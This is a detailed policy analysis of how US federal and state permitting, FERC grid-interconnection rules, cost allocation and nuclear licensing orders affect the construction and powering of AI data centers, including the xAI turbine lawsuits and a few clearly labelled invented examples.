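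NEPA review applies only to "major federal actions", such as issuing a federal permit, leasing federal land or providing enough money to control a project. A state air permit does not count, even though a federal statute requires it. A company that buys dry farmland and takes its power from the local utility may therefore not need NEPA review. When NEPA does apply, the agency can use a categorical exclusion, write an environmental assessment (a shorter study of whether the effects might be significant), or write a full environmental impact statement.

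The federal permit that private developers are most likely to need, for filling wetlands, has become easier to avoid. In 2023 the Supreme Court limited the Clean Water Act to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger waters. Willson (2026), in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, reported that a court ruling narrowing the act had let dozens of new data centers do without these permits. That change was unrelated to the energy emergency or the AI race.

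### What Order 14318 offers

A project is a Qualifying Project if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, if it "protects national security", or if the Secretary of Defense, Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

These tests exclude very few large projects. The White House defined a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts for AI, so every data center that fits the definition also passes the second test. A smaller one cannot qualify even if a secretary wants it to. The other tests matter mainly for supporting projects, such as chip factories, power lines and pipelines. The order's list of supporting projects includes equipment for gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" power, but does not clearly include wind or solar farms.

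Trump gave agencies ten days to identify existing categorical exclusions that could cover Qualifying Projects, and told the White House Council on Environmental Quality to coordinate new ones. An exclusion saves a great deal of time when it applies, but the agency needs reason to believe that the work normally has no significant environmental effect. That is plausible for an extra building on an industrial estate, and much less so for a data center campus with its own gas plant.

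The provision on federal money is more aggressive. Congress has excluded loans, grants and similar aid from NEPA where the agency has too little control over how the recipient uses them. Trump told agencies to presume that they lack such control whenever federal aid is less than 50% of a project's cost. Under that presumption, a company could receive $2.4 billion toward a $5 billion data center without the aid triggering a NEPA review. A court could disagree, since the president set the 50% threshold. The presumption would also be hard to defend if the agency dictated how the company built the site. It covers only the aid, so NEPA would still apply to a federal wetland permit for the same project.

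For projects that do need federal approval, the order relies on FAST-41, a program Congress created in 2015 to coordinate permits for large infrastructure. A federal agency, the Permitting Council, publishes each project's permits and deadlines online. A project can first enter as a "transparency project", whose schedule anyone can follow, and then become a "covered project", which is entitled to a comprehensive timetable. FAST-41 does not relax any environmental standard. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*, data storage projects were already eligible, so the order's main addition was the power plants and factories that support them.

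The order takes a similar approach to wetlands and endangered species, replacing many separate decisions with one general decision. The Army Corps issues nationwide permits, which approve a type of work in advance if each project does little damage. The law firm noted that one of these permits already covered some data centers, but only if they destroyed less than half an acre of wetland and notified the Corps first. The AI Action Plan proposed a permit without either condition, while the order only asked the Army to study whether data centers needed their own permit.

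Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency must consult federal wildlife officials before approving an action that could harm a protected species. Trump told agencies to hold one consultation covering the next ten years of common construction work at federal sites that the Interior and Energy Departments would choose. This avoids repeating the same analysis of roads and foundations, though officials may learn less about the protected species at a particular site.

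Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change its air pollution regulations to speed up permits on both private and federal land. In September 2025 the EPA said that developers could begin some construction before they had an air permit, as long as that part of the project would not emit pollution, and that it planned to add this to its rules. A company could then pour the foundations of a data center while the state was still deciding whether to permit its turbines. The risk is that a half-finished building puts pressure on the state to approve the rest of the project.

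Finally, the order opens federal land to developers and asks the EPA to find suitable contaminated sites. Federal land can be cheap and already connected to the grid, but leasing it is a federal action. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the administration's preference for such land could bring projects under NEPA. A developer who chooses a federal site over a private one may therefore face a federal review that the private site would not have needed.

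Beveridge & Diamond expected many of these changes to require new regulations, which take a long time to issue and can lead to lawsuits. Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth* (2026) found that nobody had sued over the order itself by March 2026. The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that the order is lawful, since opponents usually can't sue until an agency applies it.

### An invented project

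The following company and all its figures are invented. Prairie Compute wants to build a 300-megawatt AI data center on private farmland for $4 billion. It plans to build its own gas plant, hopes for a $1.2 billion federal loan guarantee, and needs a road that would fill two acres of protected wetland.

The project qualifies because it needs more than 100 megawatts. The loan guarantee covers 30% of the cost, so the agency presumes the guarantee does not trigger NEPA. But two acres exceeds the general permit's half-acre limit, so the company needs an individual permit from the Army Corps. That permit requires NEPA review and, if protected species are present, a wildlife consultation. The Corps can put the project into FAST-41 and publish a schedule. Prairie Compute still needs zoning approval from the county and an air permit from the state.

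| Step (invented times) | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Wetland permit and NEPA review | 18 months | 9 months |
| State air permit | 12 months | 12 months |
| County zoning | 10 months | 10 months |
| Delivery of gas turbines | 60 months | 60 months |

If the company orders its turbines on the first day, they arrive after 60 months under both the old and new schedules, so the shorter federal review saves no time. But a bank may refuse to pay for turbines until every permit is in place. In that case, the old schedule takes 18 + 60 = 78 months and the new one takes 12 + 60 = 72, because the state air permit is now the slowest. The data center opens six months earlier, although the federal review is nine months shorter.

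Prairie Compute could also move the road and fill only a third of an acre, which would let it use the general permit and avoid the individual review. If the bank still required every permit first, the new design would save the same six months as the order, because the 12-month state air permit would again be the slowest.

### The procedures that depend on the emergency

Two sets of permitting shortcuts rely on the energy emergency, unlike those in Order 14318. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced emergency procedures for energy projects, mostly on federal land. Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* reports that the procedures limit environmental assessments to 14 days and full impact statements to 28, and exclude wind and solar projects. The department had said that assessments usually took up to a year and full statements about two years.

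Officials can write a report in 14 days, particularly if the developer has already collected the data, but that is too little time to observe a stream through a dry season or give nearby residents much chance to find mistakes. The department completed its first such review, of a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah, in 11 days.

The procedures do not cover data centers, which are not energy projects. They could indirectly help a data center if its gas supply or power plant used federal land.

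The Army Corps has long had emergency rules that let its officials shorten the normal process when waiting would endanger life, destroy property or cause sudden and serious economic hardship. In Order 14156, the White House told agencies to use these rules as fully as the law allowed for energy projects, and to report on them every 30 days. Mayer Brown's *Lawsuit Challenging Trump Energy Order May Be Premature* mentions two projects in Washington State that the Corps accepted for emergency treatment, a gas pipeline repair and the widening of a floodplain. A broken pipeline might well be an emergency, but it is harder to see how the floodplain work was an energy project.

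On May 9, 2025, Washington and 14 other states sued Trump, the Corps and the federal council on historic preservation. The states argued that such shortcuts are for the aftermath of hurricanes, floods and major oil spills, Newsday reported. A White House spokeswoman replied that the president decides what is a national emergency, "not state attorneys or the courts". In January 2026 the states added the Interior Department to the suit, accusing it of skipping environmental reviews. E&E News' *Blue states sue Interior for bypassing NEPA, ESA* summarized the states' view of the emergency as "an imaginary crisis".

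The states can win without persuading a judge that Trump's energy emergency declaration was wrong, because the Corps and the Interior Department must still meet the conditions in their own rules. But they must also show that particular shortcuts harmed them, and the administration calls that harm "speculative" (Farah, 2026, *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency*). Robert Glicksman, a law professor quoted by Mayer Brown, thought in 2025 that a court might prefer to wait for a final permit.

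In March 2026, the government asked the judge to dismiss the case. The latest entry in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order* shows that both sides have completed their arguments and the judge is still considering them. The appeals court's September ruling on the Campbell coal plant does not bind this judge and concerned a different statute, but the states can cite its narrow reading of the word "emergency".

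### The Supreme Court and Congress

Two larger changes to environmental review came from outside the White House. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The justices unanimously reversed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer substantially to the agency's choices about how much to study.

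The decision gives an agency that approves a pipeline a better argument for ignoring the pollution from a data center that somebody else will build at the far end. The argument is weaker if the pipeline and data center are parts of one project. Agencies also often write longer reviews than they need because of the threat of lawsuits, which the decision reduces.

The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations on how all agencies carry out NEPA. Each agency now relies more on its own procedures. In *Shifts in NEPA Affecting Data Center Development*, Beveridge & Diamond expected shorter reviews but also delays from challenges to the new procedures.

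In Congress, Republican Bruce Westerman and Democrat Jared Golden proposed the SPEED Act in 2025 to limit environmental lawsuits and repeated federal reviews. Data centers were a key subject at the bill's hearing, according to Mondaq's *Data Centers a Driving Force Behind Bipartisan Permitting Reform*. Congress later passed a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, described it as a major boost to the AI boom.

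Liu and colleagues reported that the act sets tighter deadlines for reviews and permits and gives developers more protection from lawsuits. The act also reduces some state powers, including those to challenge projects over water quality and to delay certain interstate power lines. Experts expected the act to speed up the power lines that data centers need.

Environmental groups disagreed about the bill, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). New power lines help wind and solar farms as well as data centers. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026), opponents argued that the bill would bring more gas-powered data centers, dirtier air and higher electricity bills. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026)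 called the bill's data center provisions "neither all good nor all bad".

Martin Heinrich, who had forced the 2025 vote on ending the energy emergency, was one of the senators who presented the bill in September, so he evidently did not object to faster permits in themselves. Congress acted nearly two years later than Trump, but it could change the statutes themselves, and the next president cannot revoke the result unilaterally.

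### Results by late 2026

The wetland permit is the clearest rule change, though a modest one. The Corps' 2026 nationwide permits explicitly cover AI data centers, but only for small wetland fills, according to Compute Law Blog, an anonymous site. If so, the Corps kept the size limit that the Action Plan had proposed removing.

The first data center entered FAST-41 on April 2, 2026, more than eight months after the order. The project would add two buildings to a campus near Richmond, Virginia, owned by the developer QTS. Four buildings were already operating there, and QTS had finished them without the program. The Permitting Council (2026) announced that QTS expected construction of the new buildings to begin by January 2028.

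A much larger project followed on June 16. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes a planned 10-gigawatt complex in Pike County, Ohio, partly on a former Energy Department site. The sponsor, SB Energy, plans to build new gas plants and a data center for training frontier models. At full size, the complex would need about as much electricity as eight million homes. Federal coordination could save substantial time here because the project uses federal land and the Army Corps leads its permitting. But entering the program does not mean the project is approved, and the announcement gave no opening date.

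The Energy Department had chosen four other sites for AI data centers in July 2025, the day after the order. It started looking for them under Biden, so the order was only partly responsible. Choosing a site and inviting developers also leaves several steps before a data center is running.

Compute Law Blog repeats a claim that FAST-41 can shorten reviews by about 18 months, citing the Permitting Council's account of its own achievements. The figure is very unlikely to be based on completed data centers, since the first one joined the program only in April. *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41*, a George Washington University study, warned against applying its timing results to all NEPA reviews, because projects must meet special criteria to take part. A fair test would compare similar data centers inside and outside the program, but too few have joined to make that comparison.

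### What else holds projects up

In July 2026, *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* (Dorsey and Wagoner 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that developers had delayed or canceled half of their construction plans at the beginning of the year. Dorsey and Wagoner blamed local bans, changes to the tax code and an overcrowded grid. They argued for deregulation but did not list federal environmental review among the causes. The Bloomberg report was about the industry's reliance on Chinese electrical equipment.

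Getting equipment is often the slowest part. Developers face a long wait for gas turbines and can wait more than two years for big transformers, which change the voltage of incoming power. Connecting to the grid can take just as long. A faster wetland permit doesn't shorten these waits.

Local opposition has grown quickly. By July 2026 at least 54 local governments had paused data center construction, and a March 2026 poll found that 65% of Americans opposed building a data center in their own community. Liu and colleagues reported that in November voters and local bodies passed more than 40 further measures to pause or restrict construction, including at least 17 complete bans. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pauses or new restrictions.

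On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause when Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that applications complete by that date can continue, and that local permits are unaffected. The pause lasts until another agency has studied the effects on electricity, water, air and noise. Hochul expected this to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that her order has no fixed deadline.

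Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts in 2025. Still, the state had not attracted the largest sites, so its pause probably hurts the industry less than the same policy would in Virginia or Texas. The Associated Press' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported the industry's objection that such measures mean fewer jobs and help China in the AI race. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills had vetoed a similar pause because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had lost its mill.

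The data center industry is much better established in Oregon. Governor Tina Kotek first stopped new data center projects on state land in September 2026. In October she told regulators to pause air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). Most large sites need at least one of those permits, so the pause also affected projects on private land. She wanted time for an advisory committee to report and for legislators to act. Amazon, which runs more than a dozen large data centers in eastern Oregon, complained that she had not consulted workers, companies or towns, and warned that the pause could eliminate thousands of jobs.

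The small city of Umatilla, Oregon, then declared its own emergency to protect its tax revenue, whereas Trump had declared one to build energy projects faster. Umatilla has more than 20 data centers operating or under development. Its council cited "the threat of widespread financial loss", according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Oregon law allows cities to declare emergencies. City staff told the council that the city's reserves were healthy, but that the pause could delay plans such as a new police station.

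Hochul and Kotek could do this because states issue most air and water permits under federal law. Trump can tell the EPA to rewrite the national rules, but the Clean Air Act generally allows states to be stricter. The December 2026 act takes away some state powers but doesn't change who makes most zoning and permit decisions.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built its first large data center, Colossus, in southwest Memphis in 2024. The grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. Environmental lawyers photographed 35 of them in the spring of 2025. None had an air permit, and local officials had treated them as temporary equipment that did not need one.

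To get an air permit, a company must estimate how much its turbines will pollute before it installs them. For a large source, the company must usually also fit modern pollution controls, and officials check whether the remaining emissions would make the surrounding air too polluted. People living nearby can comment before the turbines start. If the company skips the permit, residents have to discover the pollution afterwards and prove where it came from.

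In June 2025 the city of Memphis had the air tested at three places on two days and reported no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants it measured. Environmental lawyers objected that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee later used satellite data to estimate that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near the data center had risen by 79% since it opened. Satellite data cover a much longer period than the city's tests, but they cannot easily separate the turbines' pollution from that of traffic and other industry in the area. Neither result shows how much pollution people inhaled over the year.

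In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The company said it would fit them with controls that would make the site the cleanest of its kind in the country. If that is accurate, the company could have fitted the controls from the start.

xAI then did something similar just across the state line. It built a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center, Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator told the company that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than 12 months. In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP sued. It said the plant had at least 27 turbines without permits, able to generate at least 495 megawatts, and that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to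 dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a higher allegation of more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Both figures are the opponents' claims about annual emissions, and nobody has yet tested them in court.

On October 19, 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to let the Justice Department end the case, and on October 30 she rejected xAI's own request. She ruled that the plant was not a "mobile source" and that Mississippi's assurance did not bind the court, though she accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view. She also rejected xAI's argument that letting citizens enforce the Clean Air Act is unconstitutional. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that, in a separate lawsuit about noise from the plant, xAI and its parent company SpaceX have called several of the residents'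 claims legally "flawed".

xAI did not need Order 14318 or the energy emergency for any of this. State and local officials gave it the exemptions, and it obtained power months or years before a utility could have supplied it. xAI can reasonably say that it relied on what Mississippi told it. But people in Southaven had no say in that assurance, and they lost the chance to comment before the turbines arrived.

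The lawsuit will test whether the possible penalty is large enough to deter other companies from doing the same. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, which is little compared with the billions of dollars a large AI data center costs. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum for a year would be about $1.2 billion.

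## Connecting data centers to the grid and paying for it

Unlike xAI, most developers wait for a grid connection, which can take longer than building the data center. The administration tried to shorten the wait through FERC, an independent commission. FERC agreed that the problem was urgent but did less than the Energy Secretary had asked.

### From request to connection

A developer who wants grid power starts with the local utility. Engineers add the new demand to a model of the nearby lines and substations, then check whether anything would overload if a line or power plant failed. If so, they list the upgrades needed. The utility builds them and recovers the money through its rates.

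In PJM, each company that owns transmission lines has its own procedure for this, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). PJM's tariff, the FERC-approved rulebook of prices and conditions, had no study rules specific to large loads. The data center is not usually PJM's customer at all. Its utility requests transmission service on its behalf, or adds the new demand to a service it already has. The route affects who pays:

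| How the upgrade comes about | Who pays for it in PJM |
|---|---|
| A customer files a new request for transmission service | That customer pays for whatever would not have been needed otherwise |
| A transmission owner plans a local upgrade | All transmission customers in that owner's zone |
| PJM plans a major regional line | Half by each zone's share of demand, half by how much each zone uses the line |

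A data center that uses as much power as planned pays for a large part of a local grid upgrade through its own bills. If it opens late or never reaches the size its developer asked for, other customers in the zone cover the difference.

States have traditionally controlled how data centers connect to the grid because a data center is a retail customer, like a household. The Federal Power Act leaves retail sales, local distribution and power plants to the states, so state commissions decide who may sell electricity to a data center and on what terms. That worked well enough when large new customers were factories, but AES Ohio, a utility around Dayton, told FERC that it expected more than 6.3 gigawatts of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak demand.

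Duplicate requests slow grid connection studies, and new power lines and power plants take longer to build than data centers. Faster studies would not shorten the time needed to manufacture transformers or complete construction.

### The October 2025 direction

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for national rules on connecting large loads. He acted under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, according to the law firm White & Case. That section, which does not require an emergency, lets the secretary propose a rule and set a reasonable deadline for a decision, but FERC makes the decision. In 2017, Energy Secretary Rick Perry used the same power to propose extra payments for coal and nuclear plants, and FERC unanimously rejected his proposal.

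Wright asked for final action by April 30, 2026. He relied on the shortage claim and cited his own department's July 2025 study. He wanted standard procedures for loads above 20 megawatts that connect directly to the transmission system, with faster studies for customers willing to cut their power use. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026) quotes his aim of "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection.

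He also proposed studying data centers together with new power plants. If a plant and a data center connect at the same place, much of the power doesn't have to travel, so the two together may need fewer new lines than either would alone.

The most contentious part was Wright's assertion that FERC has jurisdiction over the grid connection itself, which states and utilities had always handled.

### What FERC did instead

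Two weeks before the deadline, the commissioners said they agreed with Wright about the urgency and intended to act. On June 18, 2026, they issued six orders, one to each regional grid operator they regulate. Each operator had 60 days to show that its tariff was fair without special provisions for large loads, or to explain how it would fix the tariff. An operator preparing its own reforms could ask for a pause of up to 90 more days.

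FERC justified the orders partly with the race claim, listing "leading the global race on artificial intelligence" among the benefits of faster power. But Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* pointed out that the orders "do not change any tariff". Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, wrote that FERC had done less than the administration wanted but had put the operators on a "short leash".

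Wright had asked for one national rule. The commissioners said the six regions' markets and geography differ too much for a single solution to be efficient. The orders did not cover places without a regional operator, including most of the Southeast, but FERC kept Wright's proceeding open for possible action there.

The commissioners claimed exclusive authority over how operators and line owners study transmission service for large loads. They argued that these studies determine which upgrades get built, and that the cost of the upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates. They left the terms of retail sales, the choice of supplier and the siting of data centers to the states. They wrote that they "need not comprehensively address" the rest of Wright's claim.

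The narrower claim was probably prudent. States would have gone to court to challenge a federal takeover of connections, and developers could have spent years not knowing which rules applied. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves much of the process unchanged.

For the part they did claim, the commissioners suggested that operators finish their studies within 60 to 90 days of a request, a demanding standard. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). Wright's department applauded the orders.

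### Faster connection in return for flexibility

A utility builds for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a customer who agrees to use less power in those hours can often connect before grid upgrades are finished.

In a hypothetical district, the lines can carry 1,000 megawatts. Existing customers use at most 700 megawatts in all but 100 hours of the year, and their demand peaks at 850. A developer wants to connect a 300-megawatt data center.

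| Megawatts | Ordinary hours | Worst hour |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 700 or less | 850 |
| Room left on the lines | 300 or more | 150 |
| Data center's demand | 300 | 300 |
| Cut required | 0 | 150 |

Peak demand would be 1,150 megawatts with a guaranteed ("firm") connection, so the developer must wait for a new line. A flexible connection lets the data center open now if it cuts its use by up to 150 megawatts in the worst hour. If the cuts average 75 megawatts over the 100 hours, the data center gives up 7,500 megawatt-hours a year, or 0.3% of the roughly 2.6 million it would otherwise use. It can delay some computing, or cover the gap with batteries or generators.

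The developer could instead build 150 megawatts of generation on the site. A contract with a distant power plant would not help, because the line is the bottleneck. Such a contract would help in a region with enough lines but too few plants, which is closer to PJM's problem.

This arrangement works less well as more customers join. If a second 300-megawatt data center connects on the same terms, the two together need 600 megawatts, but only 300 are available when existing customers use 700. The data centers then have to cut their power use on far more than a few hot afternoons, and the district needs the new line after all.

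Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central plains, has gone furthest. In June 2026 FERC approved its interruptible service for large loads. The service is limited to seven years to encourage customers to arrange permanent supply. SPP also has a fast process for power plants built to serve a particular large load no more than two substations away. It charges developers a $10,000 fee and a deposit of at least $100,000 for the main study to discourage speculative requests.

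In December 2025, FERC told PJM to offer data centers built beside power plants a similar option, a service that PJM can interrupt. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that customers on this service pay no charge for generating capacity, because PJM does not plan capacity for them.

These arrangements can shift risk from the grid to people living nearby. When a data center stops drawing grid power, it often starts its diesel generators, and neighbors breathe the exhaust on what may already be the hottest and smoggiest days of the year.

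### The plan FERC rejected

PJM wanted to apply the bargain to data centers connecting anywhere in its region, and to make it compulsory for those without their own supply. On August 13, 2026, it asked FERC to approve its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026). New customers of 50 megawatts or more that did not bring enough new generation would have to reduce their use before PJM cut off anyone else. From the 2029/2030 auction, PJM would also stop buying capacity for them so that their demand would not raise prices for other customers.

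On October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan. PJM would have decided which retail customers lose power first, but the commissioners wrote that the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales "to the states alone" (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026). They also thought the plan might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). They kept two small pieces, the 50-megawatt definition of a large load and a registry of such customers, according to an investor newsletter (Gayed, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, 2026).

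The ruling was consistent with FERC's caution in June, but it left PJM with neither a clear right to turn data centers away nor permission to cut them off first in a shortage. In March the commissioners had declined to rule that PJM may refuse customers it cannot serve reliably, RTO Insider reported. States could order data centers to be cut off first, as Texas did for its own grid in 2025, but a shortage in one PJM state affects the others.

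FERC had also held up PJM's other remedy, a special auction to pay for new power plants. PJM planned to take offers from September 30, but FERC gave the auction only partial approval because of concerns about who would pay, according to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026). In January the governors of all 13 PJM states had joined the White House in calling for such an auction. They wanted the electricity suppliers of data centers to pay if those data centers had neither brought new capacity nor agreed to have their power cut.

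The grid operators responded to the June orders on November 16, about when a full 90-day pause would have ended. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, reported sweeping proposals from five operators. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported that PJM proposed studying data centers and power plants together in a single one-year review, while others concentrated on flexibility, customers' own supply and clearer costs. PJM's joint review draws on one of Wright's ideas but would take much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had suggested. The main changes were still proposals more than a year after Wright's direction.

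### Who pays

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build, bring or buy the new power generation their data centers need, and to pay for the grid upgrades, whether or not they use the power. They also promised to make backup generators available when the grid is short of power.

The pledge is voluntary, and a household whose bill rises cannot sue a company for breaking it. Its terms become binding only as part of a contract or a rule that a regulator enforces. The Department of Energy (2026) presented FERC's June orders as a step toward making them binding. PJM had cited the pledge in support of its August plan, so FERC's rejection of the plan removed one of the more direct ways of enforcing the pledge.

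Some companies have signed binding contracts to pay for new power plants. Xie and colleagues report that Meta agreed to cover the costs of three gas units, with a combined capacity of about 2.26 gigawatts, that Entergy is building in Louisiana to supply Meta's Hyperion data center. Such a contract protects other customers from those costs while it lasts, but a gas plant can keep running after the contract ends.

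Transmission costs are harder to assign. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of demand growth in Dominion's part of PJM, mainly from data centers in Virginia, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across the region. Buckeye has an interest in this argument because its members pay part of such costs, but PJM's cost-sharing rules can make Ohioans pay for lines that serve Virginia.

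In June FERC asked for clearer accounts of upgrade costs and for agreements that would hold customers to their share. Ratepayer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order still failed to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

Data centers' effect on household bills varies by place. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that states with faster growth in demand tended to have smaller increases in electricity prices over the previous five years. A utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales. That evidence mostly predates the largest AI data centers, and it does not apply where supply is already tight.

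PJM's December 2025 auction set a capacity price of about $333 per megawatt per day. At that price, a household that uses two kilowatts at the peak would pay roughly $243 a year if its supplier passed on the full cost. The market monitor attributed 40% of the auction's costs to data centers that had not yet opened, which comes to about $8 a month for this household. The charge does not start until June 2027.

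### When many data centers disconnect at once

Grid operators prepare for the sudden loss of a large power plant. Data centers have made a sudden loss of demand a serious risk too. Their computers tolerate only tiny changes in voltage, so when the voltage dips, protective equipment switches the building to batteries and then generators. If many data centers do this at once, the grid has too much power, and its voltage and frequency rise. If they rise far enough, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which can start a blackout.

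This happened on a manageable scale in northern Virginia on July 10, 2024. Equipment failed on a 230-kilovolt line, and automatic attempts to restore the line caused six faults in less than 90 seconds. NERC found that about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand disappeared. Many of the backup systems counted the voltage dips and, after the third within a minute, stayed disconnected from the grid until somebody reset them by hand. Voltage rose, operators had to bring it back down, and the data centers took hours to return. There was no blackout, but the lost demand was more than the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta plans five gigawatts of data center capacity at Hyperion alone.

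Flexible connections rely on the same equipment. Switching to backup power helps the grid when an operator requests it and the change is gradual, but an uncoordinated switch within seconds can be dangerous.

AI training adds a smaller, more frequent disturbance because thousands of chips work and pause together. Xie and colleagues found that power use in the training runs they examined rose and fell mainly over seconds. Batteries can smooth these swings, but not every site has enough.

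Better engineering can reduce both problems. SPP requires large loads to report their use in real time, let operators disconnect them remotely, and follow guidelines for staying connected through brief voltage dips. These loads may not change their demand by more than 20 megawatts a minute unless told to, so a 300-megawatt data center would take at least 15 minutes to go from zero to full power. In its June order, FERC told PJM to adopt operating requirements for large loads or explain why its tariff is adequate without them.

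## Faster licensing of nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors can supply data centers in any weather, but new ones take longer to build than almost any other power source. On May 23, 2025, Trump signed four executive orders to get reactors built faster. These orders bear more directly on reactor safety than any other part of the AI and energy program.

### What the commission checks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed civilian reactors since 1975. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety, and Congress separated the two jobs because they conflicted.

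A company that wants to build a reactor must show that the reactor would shut down and stay cool after a pipe break, an earthquake or a loss of outside power, and that little radioactive material would escape if those protections failed. Engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check the company's calculations and send back questions. They also examine the site, the security arrangements, the emergency plans and the operators' training. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, also reviews the application. Neighbors and states can challenge an application before the commission's judges in a contested hearing.

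Before 2025, the time it took to get permission to build a reactor varied a great deal. Kairos Power got a permit for a small test reactor in Tennessee in about two years. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for two large reactors in March 2008 and received their license in February 2012. Florida Power & Light waited almost nine years for permission to build two reactors at Turkey Point and has not built them.

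In Executive Order 14300, the White House blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for the industry's decline. It cited 133 completed reactors authorized between 1954 and 1978, and only two authorized since then that had entered commercial operation. But the NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and their owners finished only the two at Vogtle. Cheap natural gas and high construction costs stopped most of the others. Supporters of the order can fairly answer that slow, expensive reviews also discourage companies from applying, which a count of licenses doesn't show.

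### AI in the four orders

All four orders mention AI or data centers, though none gives them as the only reason.

| Order | Words about AI | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| 14299, military and Energy Department sites | Reactors "for the purpose of powering AI infrastructure" | A reactor at an Energy Department site by November 2027 and at an Army base by September 30, 2028 |
| 14300, the NRC | Power for "energy-intensive industries such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing" | Decisions on new reactors within 18 months; 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050 |
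| 14301, test reactors | "new applications to support data centers" | Three test reactors running by July 4, 2026 |
| 14302, fuel, finance and workers | "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" | Ten large reactors under construction by 2030 |

AI is most prominent in Order 14299. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), listed powering AI computing among the order's national security aims. Trump also told the Energy Department to set aside at least 20 metric tons of a more highly enriched uranium fuel that many new designs need. The fuel is for private reactors that would operate on department sites and power "AI and other infrastructure".

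The same order could turn some data centers connected with Energy Department sites into "critical defense facilities". Congress created that category in 2015 for places vital to national defense and vulnerable to losing outside power. If the president declares a grid security emergency, for example because of a cyberattack, the Energy Secretary can order companies to protect or restore power to these facilities. A data center with this status might therefore get its power back before ordinary customers.

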